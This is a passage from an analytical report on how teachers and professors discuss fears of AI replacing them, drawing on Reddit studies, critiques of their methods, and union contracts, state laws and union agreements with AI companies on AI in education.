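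DeVito and colleagues are more optimistic about the discussions they collected, because only 45.2% of comments had the same sentiment as the post they replied to. They took this as a sign of real dialogue rather than an echo chamber. But about 39% would have matched by chance if posts and comments both had the overall mixture of sentiments and were otherwise unrelated, so 45.2% shows at most a weak tendency to match. A comment can also differ in sentiment from a post without disagreeing with it. If someone answered the invented post with "You sound like a wonderful teacher and any school would be lucky to have you", the comment would be positive and the post negative, but the two writers might agree completely about AI.

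Volunteer moderators remove some posts before most people can read them. In 2022, moderators at r/Teachers were deleting abusive posts almost daily, and the forum had long attracted trolls and disgruntled students. A student angry about a grade might now tell teachers that ChatGPT will soon take their jobs. If a moderator deletes that post quickly, a researcher searching the forum months later won't find it. If it stays up, the researcher may collect dozens of indignant replies from teachers, and a topic model will probably classify them all as discussion of AI's effect on the profession.

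## How job fears differ between teacher forums and over time

Career worries are a modest part of what people write about AI in Reddit's education forums, and their share doesn't seem to have grown since 2023. Nurses and medical students write about them far more than schoolteachers or professors do. The best evidence comes from Yüce, who collected about 270,000 posts and comments mentioning AI from 26 forums between November 2022 and April 2026, roughly 18 times as much material as DeVito and colleagues had.

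### Career worries in 26 forums

Yüce kept any post or comment that contained the word "AI" or the name of a tool such as ChatGPT. A topic model sorted these entries into 17 themes, and a language model discarded irrelevant entries, including many by law students discussing the LLM, a master's degree in law that shares its abbreviation with "large language model". Yüce then grouped the themes into five clusters.

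| Cluster | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Academic integrity | 37.1% |
| Teaching and pedagogy | 28.0% |
| Career and future anxiety | 15.7% |
| Policy and deliberation | 13.2% |
| Niche and professional | 6.0% |

The career cluster contains three themes: personal worries about careers and money (10.2% of all entries), choosing degrees (4.5%), and AI replacing whole professions (0.9%). The last theme seems closest to whether AI will reduce the number of teachers, but its 2,304 entries cover every profession.

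The figure for the cluster is more reliable than those for the themes. Two people who checked a sample of 583 posts chose the same cluster 62% of the time but the same theme only 43% of the time. The theme about whole professions is especially unreliable, because it merged into personal career worries when Yüce reran the topic model without the irrelevant entries. The 0.9% is therefore a poor measure of how much people on these forums write about AI replacing workers.

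Personal career worries take up very different shares of the AI discussion in different forums.

| Forum | Personal career worries, as a share of AI entries |
|---|---|
| r/nursing | 32% |
| r/medicalschool | 31% |
| r/DentalSchool | 28% |
| r/premed | 21% |
| r/LawSchool | 18% |
| r/highereducation | 14% |
| r/TeachingUK | 10% |
| r/Teachers | 12% or less |
| r/Professors | 10% or less |

The last two figures are upper limits, and the true ones may well be lower, because Yüce lists only the three largest themes in each forum and career worries aren't among them in either. The 12 forums with a published share account for about 12,300 of the 25,767 entries in this theme. That leaves about 13,500 for the other 14 forums, or 7.5% of their AI entries on average. More than half of those AI entries come from r/Teachers and r/Professors.

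These are shares of the discussion of AI. Only about 0.7% of all entries in r/Teachers mentioned AI, compared with 4.3% in r/Professors. Even at the 12% limit, fewer than one entry in a thousand in r/Teachers was about AI and careers. The real number must be somewhat higher, because the search missed replies that don't name AI, such as "It'll replace us all".

Yüce concludes that career anxiety is concentrated among students on professional courses. This seems right for medicine, dentistry and law, but not for nursing. Many people in r/nursing already work as nurses. In r/StudentNurse, the separate forum for trainees, people mostly discuss changes to assessment and using AI to study, and career worries make up at most 9% of the AI entries. The labels for writers were faculty, student, both and unclear, so working nurses could not be identified.

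The same labels probably make teachers look more worried than they are. Of the career entries that the language model attributed to faculty or students, 52% came from faculty, which includes schoolteachers and teaching assistants. But students started 83% of the career threads in which both groups took part and the starter's role was known. A professor who reassures a student about the future of accountancy would count as faculty writing about career anxiety. The labels are also rough, since they matched one human checker's only 57% of the time and another's 63%.

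### What teachers and professors write about instead

Schoolteachers write more about how AI affects their pupils' thinking. The largest themes in r/Teachers are short emotional reactions to AI in class (14%), catching and punishing misconduct (13%), and the quality of learning (12%). One of the most popular posts there called AI "the gateway drug that will end critical thinking". In r/Professors, the largest theme is misconduct (22%), followed by analytical debate about AI (12%) and redesigning assessments (10%). In r/Academia, detecting AI writing is tied for the largest theme (17%).

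This difference probably reflects how each group encounters AI. A professor may see a student's work only as a finished essay and then has to decide who wrote it, while a schoolteacher sees the same children every day and notices when they stop trying.

Neither complaint is about losing a job. Both groups write at length about policing essays, which makes the job worse. Teachers who think AI leaves children unable to think might even conclude that children need teachers more.

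Discussion of AI on the British forum r/TeachingUK is more practical. The largest theme is using AI to get work done (20% of AI entries), and career worries come third (10%). But that 10% is only about 220 entries, so a few busy threads could have put career worries in third place.

### Change since 2022

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. Staudt Willet and Na (2024), in *Generative AI Generating Buzz*, searched 25 education forums for ChatGPT in the four months after its release. They found 345 posts and 6,463 comments, starting with a post in r/Teachers on 6 December 2022. Six of the forums had no posts about it. The discussion was mostly about students. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), whom Yüce cites, found that the effect on the workforce was already a theme in tweets about ChatGPT and education from April 2023. Tafesse, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) have since collected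 more than 230,000 tweets on generative AI and education, but teachers are harder to find on Twitter because it has no separate forums for teachers and students.

Yüce divides the Reddit discussion into three phases. Until August 2023, people argued about detecting AI writing and evading detection. From September 2023 to June 2024, the discussion turned to punishing students who used AI. Since July 2024, people have written more about practical uses and new kinds of assessment, although complaints about misconduct surged again in late 2024.

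Personal career worries peaked at 11.4% of entries in the third quarter of 2023, 1.2 points above their first-phase average. This implies a first-phase average of about 10.2%, which matches the average for the whole period, so these worries took up about the same share of the discussion after the first phase as during it.

Yüce lists career anxiety among the concerns that "emerged or grew substantially" as people got used to AI, reasoning that earlier studies had no such theme. But the theme is more likely missing because those studies used other forums and labels. DeVito and colleagues, for example, classified posts about graduates' job prospects under the future of education.

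The number of worried people can grow while their share stays steady, if the whole discussion is growing. The share can also stay steady if some groups become more worried and others less, for instance if professors' worry rose while medical students' fell. Yüce's data end in April 2026, before AI solved the famous problems that alarmed so many young mathematicians, so they can't show whether that alarm has spread to other college teachers.

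### Sentiment in r/Teachers and r/Professors

*Educators' Evolving Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tracked schoolteachers and professors separately, using 420 posts about AI and the direct replies to them. Between January 2023 and March 2025, positive sentiment fell from 84% to 71% in r/Teachers and rose from 62% to 82% in r/Professors.

The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, the word-list tool that got only 60% of comments right when DeVito and colleagues tested it. The percentages are hard to believe, especially the rating of 82% of the sentiment as positive in a forum whose main AI topic is catching cheats. Yüce used a newer tool and rated 64% of entries across the 26 forums as negative and 29% as positive. In *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), VADER rated 52% of the sentiment as positive in 1,454 Reddit narratives about AI displacing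 workers.

VADER scores posts like these as too positive because people who ask for help tend to be polite. A professor who writes "Please help, I'd love a good way to stop the cheating" uses four words that VADER scores as positive, and they outweigh "stop" and "cheating".

VADER could still detect a trend if it overrated every post by the same amount, but its error depends on how people write, which changed during these two years. If professors moved from complaining about ChatGPT to swapping tips on handwritten exams, their posts would contain more positive words even if they disliked AI as much as ever. The rise in r/Professors may reflect this shift to practical advice.

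The sample is also small for measuring change. The 420 posts are spread over two forums and 27 months, which is about eight per forum per month. If the first and last figures for each forum came from 50 posts each, chance could produce a difference of about 16 points. The 13-point fall in r/Teachers would be within that range, and the 20-point rise in r/Professors would be only a little outside it. The comments add data, but less than one would expect from their number.

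I would therefore put little weight on the fall in sentiment in r/Teachers. Neither forum's trend measures fear of job loss anyway. If that fear were driving sentiment, the college teachers' forum should have become gloomier instead, because their jobs are more exposed to AI.

### Teaching compared with other work

Teachers on Reddit tell far fewer stories about people losing work to AI than writers, artists or programmers do. Researchers on Princeton University's *ECHO* project used GPT-4o to search 20 forums for anecdotes about AI and work from December 2022 to July 2024.

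| Group | Anecdotes | Losing work to AI | Changing career | Using AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative workers | 1,222 | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Professionals (such as nurses, lawyers and programmers) | 1,460 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Educators | 455 | 14% | 13% | 73% |

The 14% for educators amounts to 63 anecdotes from the forums r/Teachers and r/education. Because the percentages are of anecdotes rather than workers, they can't show how many teachers lost a job. They do suggest that teachers who described AI's effect on their work were usually describing how they used it.

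Even the count of 63 may be too high. *Future-Proof AI Act*, the project's submission to a European Union consultation, quotes two of them, and neither is about a teacher losing a job to generative AI. One is from a tutor who had lost work to free "Star Tutors" online, apparently popular human teachers whose lessons reach millions of students. The other is from a parent of a girl in special education whose school had moved speech services to an online programme. Nagaraj Rao, Zhou and colleagues presumably chose clear examples, so some of the other 61 may be weaker. They also warn that GPT-4o may have mistaken opinions for anecdotes.

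The examples of teachers changing careers don't show that AI is pushing them out either. These two teachers moved to better jobs in technology. One, a former elementary teacher who became a software developer, said she earned twice as much and ate every meal with her husband. The other became an AI engineer.

The creative workers' stories are much more direct. A freelance writer lost their biggest client, who admitted the AI's work wasn't nearly as good but said he couldn't ignore the profit margin. Freelancers, like private tutors, can lose work overnight because clients can simply stop hiring them.

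In *AI as a threat?* (2025), Ton compared posts from 2009 to 2024 on 72 occupational forums, from actuaries to firefighters. People in jobs that rely heavily on mathematics and problem-solving expressed less concern about AI displacing them. Those in jobs centred on teaching or selling talked more about ways to use AI. This fits the Princeton counts, but it doesn't measure how much teachers fear displacement, because people in an occupation who talk a lot about using AI may also worry a lot about it.

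The result for mathematical jobs is also out of date, because young mathematicians had become very worried by autumn 2026. Teachers on Reddit were relatively calm up to 2024, but that could change just as quickly if AI became much better at the parts of the job they now consider safe.

### Close readings of teachers' posts

Researchers who read the posts themselves find more discussion of working conditions than of dismissal. *A Critical AI Media Literacy Perspective on the Future of Higher Education* (Stewart, 2026) examines 20 of the most upvoted threads about AI, with 2,617 comments, from the two largest higher education forums. Stewart argues that college teachers' discussions of cheating, policy and writing are also about labour and insecure employment.

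The clearest example is an adjunct, a college teacher on a temporary contract, who asked strangers how to detect AI because "my university hasn't given us any guidance". Stewart argues that when a university has no policy, the teacher and student bear the risk of a wrong accusation while administrators stay out of it. Adjuncts are in the worst position because they could lose their next contract over a student's complaint. An adjunct might therefore lose her job because of AI even if it does none of her teaching.

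Other professors complained about pressure to keep students enrolled. One wrote that if teachers kept failing students, the university would lose its customers, "and deans cannot have that". Several were happy to give AI their administrative work, such as summarising slides and drafting rubrics, but said universities should reduce the paperwork instead of leaving staff to automate it.

Stewart coded the threads alone and says that being a professor and Reddit user informed the analysis. Choosing popular threads also favours concerns that many professors share, such as catching students who cheat, over individual ones, such as a lecturer's expiring contract.

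*The Antecedents of Artificial Intelligence-induced Pedagogical Designing Technostress among International Science Educators* (Obmerga and Caballes, 2026) reports schoolteachers' worries about deskilling. Technostress is strain from technology that demands more than a person can cope with. In comments from January 2022 to July 2025, the study finds three sources of stress for science teachers who plan lessons with AI: disjointed lessons, uncertainty about how to use AI in science teaching, and pressure to work faster. Of the 109 comments from r/Teachers, 20 were about AI's ready-made plans restricting teachers' autonomy.

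That is a real complaint about the quality of the job, but the study can't show how common it is. Obmerga and Caballes started with 10,014 comments and kept the 210 that contained words such as "stress", "burnout", "anxiety" or "pressure". This search would have missed a teacher who wrote "I won't have a job in five years". It could also have picked up irrelevant comments, such as one about an AI worksheet on gas pressure, but Obmerga and Caballes checked all 210 by hand and kept every one, which is a surprisingly good result for a keyword search.

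They also discarded oddly round numbers of comments: 5,000 from r/Teachers, 2,000 from r/education, 1,500 from r/edtech and 800 from r/ScienceTeachers. This suggests that collection stopped at a fixed limit for each forum. If so, the share of comments they kept, 2.1%, isn't a reliable estimate of how often science teachers mention stress.

Teachers can also disagree about AI without much hostility. *SPECIMEN #2025-G*, a 2026 conference paper, examines r/Teachers threads in which someone shared a successful lesson made with AI. The replies discussed creativity, labour and who owns the material, and some teachers suggested having students debate the ethics. Such threads are mostly about task loss, because the poster had already handed part of the lesson planning to AI.

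### Arguments for and against replacement

People on these forums who expect AI to replace teachers can point to its low cost and wide reach. The tutor whom Nagaraj Rao and colleagues quote accepted that the free online tutors were better and could reach millions of students at once. This argument for replacement is stronger in tutoring than in schools.

A second argument is that managers will accept something worse if it saves money or trouble. The parent of the girl in special education complained that the school had bought an online service "instead of hiring another" speech specialist. The school was struggling to provide the service, so it may have had no one to hire. Other occupations offer better evidence, such as the case of the freelance writer's client. Nurses in Yüce's data also expected AI to reduce staffing and leave the remaining staff with the most stressful work. Teachers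 could reasonably fear that software will similarly teach the easy pupils and leave fewer adults to handle the difficult ones.

In Stewart's threads, one professor had rediscovered a love of teaching after making students leave their phones and laptops at the door and write by hand. Others doubted that this could work in large courses. If they are right, keeping AI out of students' work requires more teachers per student. A college could hire more, but one short of money is more likely to keep the large classes and switch to quizzes that software can mark. One humanities teacher in the threads had already decided to replace papers with quizzes and exams.

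The best-known argument that teachers will keep their jobs is that children need supervision. Someone in Yüce's data wrote that schools would still exist "because you need childcare". This is a good reason to expect schools to keep employing adults, but not necessarily qualified teachers, since Alpha School's guides also supervise children. The argument also doesn't apply to college teachers, whose students don't need supervision.

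Motivation is probably the stronger argument, although teachers mostly raise it as a complaint about students. A professor in Stewart's threads wrote that first-year students "simply cannot look at a blank screen and start to write". If students use AI to avoid effort, giving them more AI and no teacher seems unlikely to help. The trials in which many pupils working alone never opened the AI tutor also suggest this. However, a school could again decide that a cheaper adult is enough to keep pupils working.

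Some people doubt that their employer could manage to adopt AI. In a popular r/nursing post, a user asked how a department that couldn't replace a nine-year-old computer was going to buy AI. Many teachers would recognise the problem, but old computers do little to protect their jobs, because a chatbot needs only a web browser.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions largely because they select different posts. In the invented post from the previous section, a maths teacher praises the school's new AI tutor and then says she expects to be gone by summer. Each study would have treated this post differently, even if it had appeared in the forum and period that study covered.

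| Study | Forums and dates | What would happen to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Staudt Willet and Na | 25 education forums, to March 2023 | Missed, because it doesn't mention ChatGPT |
| Nagaraj Rao and colleagues | Two education forums, December 2022 to July 2024 | Possibly counted as job displacement |
| Gaba and De Cristofaro | Five forums, December 2022 to December 2024 | Missed, because it contains none of the search terms |
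| *Educators' Evolving Attitudes Toward AI* | r/Teachers and r/Professors, January 2023 to March 2025 | Rated as positive |
| Obmerga and Caballes | Nine forums, January 2022 to July 2025 | Dropped, because it contains no stress word |
| Stewart | Two higher education forums, about January 2024 to January 2026 | Read only if it was among the most upvoted |
| Yüce | 26 forums, November 2022 to April 2026 | Included, but perhaps under AI tools or learning |

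Search terms most affect how much fear for jobs a study finds. Gaba and De Cristofaro searched for ChatGPT, GPT and phrases such as "AI essay", "AI detector" and "AI cheating". They then labelled posts for learning, cheating, detection and emotion, but not for jobs. A post from a teacher afraid of losing her job could at most have been counted as expressing fear or anxiety. Their finding that teachers weigh AI's benefits against its harms is about learning, so it doesn't conflict with studies that find some fear for jobs.

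The choice of forum matters almost as much. Yüce's 15.7% for career and future anxiety would be lower without the medical and law forums, and the 3.1% that DeVito and colleagues found for AI's impact on teachers would probably change without the general AI forums. Neither figure is wrong, but they describe different groups of people and different subjects.

Discussion on Facebook differs again. *What Teachers Discuss and How They Perceive and Feel*, a 2026 conference paper, found four topics in 96,693 posts from the largest Facebook group for teachers interested in generative AI, and none was about jobs. The topics were teaching and administrative work, student development, tips on use and assessment, and ethics and policy, and sentiment was positive or neutral in all of them. In *K-12 Teachers' Needs, Experiences, and Attitudes with AI use in Education*, an analysis of 1,515 posts from a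 similar group, science and maths teachers wrote more about the technology and English teachers more about ethics.

Teachers join these Facebook groups to learn how to use AI, so most of those who hate it don't join. Facebook also expects people to use their real names, and a teacher may not want colleagues in the group to know that she fears being replaced. Comparing the two sites therefore can't show whether teachers in the Facebook groups are less afraid or just less willing to say so.

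## How unions and legislatures have acted on the fear

Some American college unions have won written promises that AI will not cause layoffs, and California and Illinois require a human instructor for community college courses. These protections would stop a college from directly replacing a lecturer with a chatbot, but they would do much less to stop it from leaving posts unfilled, which is probably the likelier way for AI to reduce the number of teachers. The most publicized agreements, between the American Federation of Teachers and AI companies, protect data and safety but not jobs.

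Contracts are useful evidence because a union can't get everything it asks for. If its negotiators spend time on AI instead of pay, they presumably think AI matters to their members.

### What the clauses would prevent

| Clause | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs caused by AI | Dismissing a lecturer because software now does her work | Leaving her post empty when she retires |
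| Human instructor of record | Running a course with no teacher | Larger classes |
| No evaluation by AI | Dismissing her because software rated her badly | Giving her marking to AI |
| Ownership of course materials | Building an AI course from her syllabus without her consent | Buying a similar course from a publisher |
| Consultation before adoption | Bringing in AI without telling the union | Bringing it in after the union objects |

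One of the strongest promises about layoffs is in a 2026 memorandum between Eastern Illinois University and its faculty union, which AFT (2026) quotes in a toolkit for college unions. The university agreed not to lay off anyone in a union post "as a direct result" of using generative AI. It also agreed that appointment levels should not fall for that reason, which presumably covers cutting a full-time job to half-time.

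A "direct result" would be hard to prove. If the university had a deficit, laid off four writing instructors and then bought an AI tutor to help the remaining instructors, it could say the deficit caused the layoffs. The union would need something like an internal email to show otherwise.

Lecturers at the University of California, Merced, are already in a dispute over layoffs, though not about AI. According to *Bargaining Update* (caroline, 2026), a post on their union's website, a quarter of the teaching faculty in one writing programme received layoff notices in 2025, and another 10% in spring 2026. The union has filed charges alleging that the university restructured its budget to make mass layoffs inevitable. A contract clause about layoffs caused by AI would not have helped these lecturers, even though they teach writing, which AI does well.

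The City University of New York's contract for 2023–27 requires every course, "regardless of modality", to have an instructor of record whose job title belongs to the instructional staff. The clause doesn't mention AI, but it is easier to enforce than the one at Eastern Illinois because the union only has to check who is teaching each course, not prove why anyone lost a job. The university could still replace a retiring professor with a part-time lecturer, and the instructor of record could leave much of the marking to AI.

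Neither clause would protect the number of posts. Suppose an English department has 20 lecturers who each teach eight classes of 30 students a year, for a total of 4,800 places. The university buys software that comments on first drafts and increases class sizes to 40. The department then needs only 120 classes and 15 lecturers to offer the same number of places. If five lecturers retire and the university doesn't replace them, a quarter of the posts are gone, even though nobody has been laid off and every class still has a human instructor. A limit on class size would have protected these posts better, even if it didn't mention AI.

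A broader clause could cover this case. In *Union Proposal E* (2024), a union asked its university to agree that AI "shall not be used to reduce the size of the bargaining unit" (the employees the union represents). Leaving the five posts empty would break that rule if the union could show that AI was the reason. But few managers would accept the proposal, because it would also have barred the university from using AI for any of a member's work, including writing syllabi.

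The demand for teachers to own their materials is also partly about jobs. Cook County College Teachers Union's *Facing the AI Future*, written for Illinois community colleges, describes a hypothetical dean who uploads old syllabi to an AI tool, gets back a complete online course, and presents it as a cheaper alternative to instruction. The University of Michigan's contract with its librarians, archivists and curators addresses a similar danger. It requires the university to get an employee's written consent before using AI to reproduce their voice or likeness, although the university could still use an invented voice.

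Consultation clauses vary in strength. Oregon State University's joint committee on generative AI has to meet only once a year. Heartland Community College in Illinois must, on request, show its committee any contracts with AI vendors and tell it about the potential effects on faculty roles, which could at least give teachers time to organise against a plan. However, the AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) warns that a union that leaves AI to a joint committee may give up its right to bargain over how the employer introduces the technology.

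### How employers have responded

Franklin (2026) reports in *Professor Claude?* that faculty, graduate students and staff at the University of Pittsburgh all want contracts that protect them from AI teachers and evaluators. According to USW's *Pitt Faculty Reach Tentative Agreement with University Administration*, the faculty's first contract covered more than 3,000 people and ran until 30 June 2026. They were still bargaining for a new one in mid-September, when they rallied before a session with the university.

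University of Pittsburgh's *Layoff (Staff)* (2026), a June counterproposal to the university's staff union, would allow layoffs for reasons including lack of work, lack of funding and a genuine financial emergency. These reasons are fairly standard, and the proposal doesn't apply to faculty. But "lack of work" naturally describes what happens when software takes over someone's tasks. Unless another part of the contract ruled this out, the university could lay off an administrator for that reason without mentioning AI.

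Unions at Pennsylvania's state universities are also seeking AI protections, but their talks are at an earlier stage. APSCUF (2026), which represents about 5,000 faculty and coaches there, announced that negotiations began on 12 August with a meeting about process. The current contract lasts until the end of June 2027.

When a union of Harvard University's academic workers proposed contract language on AI, the university refused. In its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Harvard claims the right to use AI "in its sole discretion" and offers the union a committee where it can raise concerns. The university had taken the same position in a memo of the same title in August 2025.

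Miami University in Ohio has also resisted. In *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning*, the Faculty Alliance of Miami asks the university not to replace faculty or librarians with generative AI, not to use it to evaluate them, and to give notice of any AI plans affecting their teaching or research. The university had rejected the language twice. The two sides still had no new contract in September, after almost six months of talks, according to The Miami Student's *FAM frustrated as negotiations with university drag on* (2026). An earlier agreement there, which the AFT lists among its "Recent Contract Wins", only committed a committee to discuss a process for reviewing AI's impact on librarians.

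The universities may have refused for reasons other than a plan to replace anyone. A contract can last four years, and a university may not want to promise how it will use a technology that changes every few months. It may also object to giving a union any say over software. Still, a university that has no intention of replacing its lecturers with AI would give up little by promising not to, and lecturers can reasonably wonder why it won't.

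### State laws on human instructors

California and Illinois have passed laws requiring human instructors for community college courses. California's AB 2370, which became law in 2024, requires the instructor of record for a course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. Illinois's HB 1859, which the governor signed in August 2025, requires a qualified faculty member for each course and forbids colleges to use AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of one.

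Both laws prohibit a course taught only by a chatbot, but neither sets a minimum number of teachers. An Illinois college could have AI deliver most of a course if a qualified instructor taught the rest. The laws also don't apply to universities or schools, so they wouldn't affect an online charter school such as Unbound Academy in Arizona.

A 2024 New York law, S7543B, comes closer to protecting jobs directly. It bars automated decision-making systems from altering the employment rights of existing state employees, including their union membership and civil service status. Most schoolteachers work for local districts, not the state, so it probably doesn't help them. As worded in the AFT's toolkit, the law covers "existing employees", so it also seems to allow the state not to replace people who leave.

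### The AFT's agreements with AI companies

The AFT, which has nearly 1.9 million members, has chosen to work with the companies whose products some of those members fear. In July 2025 it set up the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City, which trains teachers to use AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are its partners in the five-year, $23 million project (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*).

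In September 2026 Microsoft became the first of the three to sign the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). Under the standard, Microsoft can't train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security, or offer pupils chatbots that simulate friendship. School districts can add these protections to their own contracts, and Fortune (2026) notes that they could then cancel or seek damages if the company broke the rules. The agreement lasts two years, though Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice.

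None of the standard's ten principles covers layoffs, staffing or class sizes. The closest is the fourth, on human oversight, which states that AI tools "do not replace human judgment". The academy will also teach educators not to let AI grade work without human review. This keeps a person involved in grading, but one person could review the grades for many classes.

Teachers get some indirect protection. If a product is designed mainly for education, the company behind it can't use a teacher's lesson plans to train a model that might later do her planning, and it can't build long-term profiles of teachers unless the district approves in writing. These rules don't cover general office assistants, even when schools use them.

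The agreement could hardly have protected jobs, because the districts that employ teachers aren't party to it. Microsoft doesn't decide how many teachers a district employs, and the text explicitly places no obligations on districts. A district could adopt every principle in the standard and still cut teaching posts.

AFT (2026) announced on 9 November that Anthropic had signed a similar agreement with the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. The agreement has the same definitions as Microsoft's and the same ban on training models with school data. A Chinese-language report, *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* (何, 2026), adds that human educators must remain responsible for teaching and for decisions that greatly affect students. A union could cite that principle if a school tried to run a class with no teacher. But the principle doesn't set how many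 teachers a school must employ, and one teacher could be responsible for a great many pupils.

Critics, including some AFT members, see a conflict of interest in the academy. They argue that a union can't oppose AI companies effectively while accepting their money, and that the training will turn teachers into customers. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, replies that the AFT approached the companies and that nobody else was offering teachers this kind of help. She also argues that existing privacy laws were not written with AI in mind, so the union has to get enforceable terms from the companies while it campaigns for new laws. "We can get angrier and angrier, or we can act decisively," she said of the Microsoft agreement. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that she hopes the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law".

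The critics are right that the companies gain valuable access to teachers and a union's approval. But the agreements' lack of job protection is poor evidence that the money has silenced the union, since that protection would have to come from employers. The AFT also gives its college branches model contract language on job security, and AFT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the prospect of fully autonomous services "a generational threat to campus labor". A better test would be whether the union becomes less willing to fight a district that wants to replace teachers with one of these companies' products, but no such case has arisen yet.

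### What other unions want

School unions' public objections to AI are mostly about children. Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, supports New York City's one-year ban on pupils using AI in elementary, middle and most high schools. He told Sparks that student privacy was "a grave concern" and that trained teachers should examine the products before the city considers lifting the ban. In May 2026 the American Federation of Teachers called for a ban on AI tools for the youngest pupils and on companion chatbots for under-16s.

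In November 2026, Education International, the global union federation, responded to reports that Google would require schools to adopt its AI tools if they wanted to keep using its search and education services. In *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), it argued that educational needs should determine whether schools adopt AI, and warned that schools could become dependent on a few technology companies. The AFT and the National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, made similar objections. Neither union mentions teachers' jobs in its quoted statement.

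The European unions' handbook, published the same month, is more direct about employment. ETUCE (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education, says that AI "must not be used to justify staffing cuts". This would cover an employer that wants to save money anyway and uses AI as an excuse. The committee's other reasons for union involvement include workload, surveillance and threats to professional judgement. The handbook advises negotiators and doesn't bind any employer.

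### Why demands may not match fears

A union's demands don't always reflect what its members fear. Unions need allies, and parents are more likely to support a campaign about children's privacy than one about teachers' job security, so a union may talk mainly about data even if some of its members worry about being replaced.

A union may ask for a ban on AI layoffs as a precaution, even if few members expect any. The employer may also give up little by agreeing, in which case the ban doesn't show that either side thought the danger was great.

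Rutgers University's faculty union surveyed its members before drafting its AI proposal in 2026. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) reports that they were concerned about autonomy in how they use technology, freedom from surveillance, and openness about what the university buys. These concerns are about the quality of the job. Paris doesn't list AI replacing them as a concern or give any percentages, so it is unclear how many members feared it.

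National unions also supply much of the wording that local unions propose. A draft contract article from ISEA (2026), an education union, begins with five principles, the second of which is worded the same as one in NEA's policy statement. When many local unions propose the same clause, it may therefore reflect the views of a national committee more than those of local teachers.

The law also affects what unions ask for. FACCC's *Who Protects Faculty* explains that California's community colleges must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, and over how other decisions affect them. This gives unions a reason to present worries about the value of teaching as disputes about workload.

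Schoolteachers may fear losing their jobs to AI even though most of the clauses described here come from colleges. Education Week (2025) found that few school districts had clear AI policies, and the National Council on Teacher Quality, which tracks contracts in 148 large school systems, was only planning to start analysing their language on AI. Many schoolteachers already have tenure and limits on class size, so they have less need for a clause on AI. Others can't negotiate one. Texas and North Carolina, for example, don't allow public schools to bargain collectively with teachers, so teachers' fears about AI wouldn't appear in a contract there.
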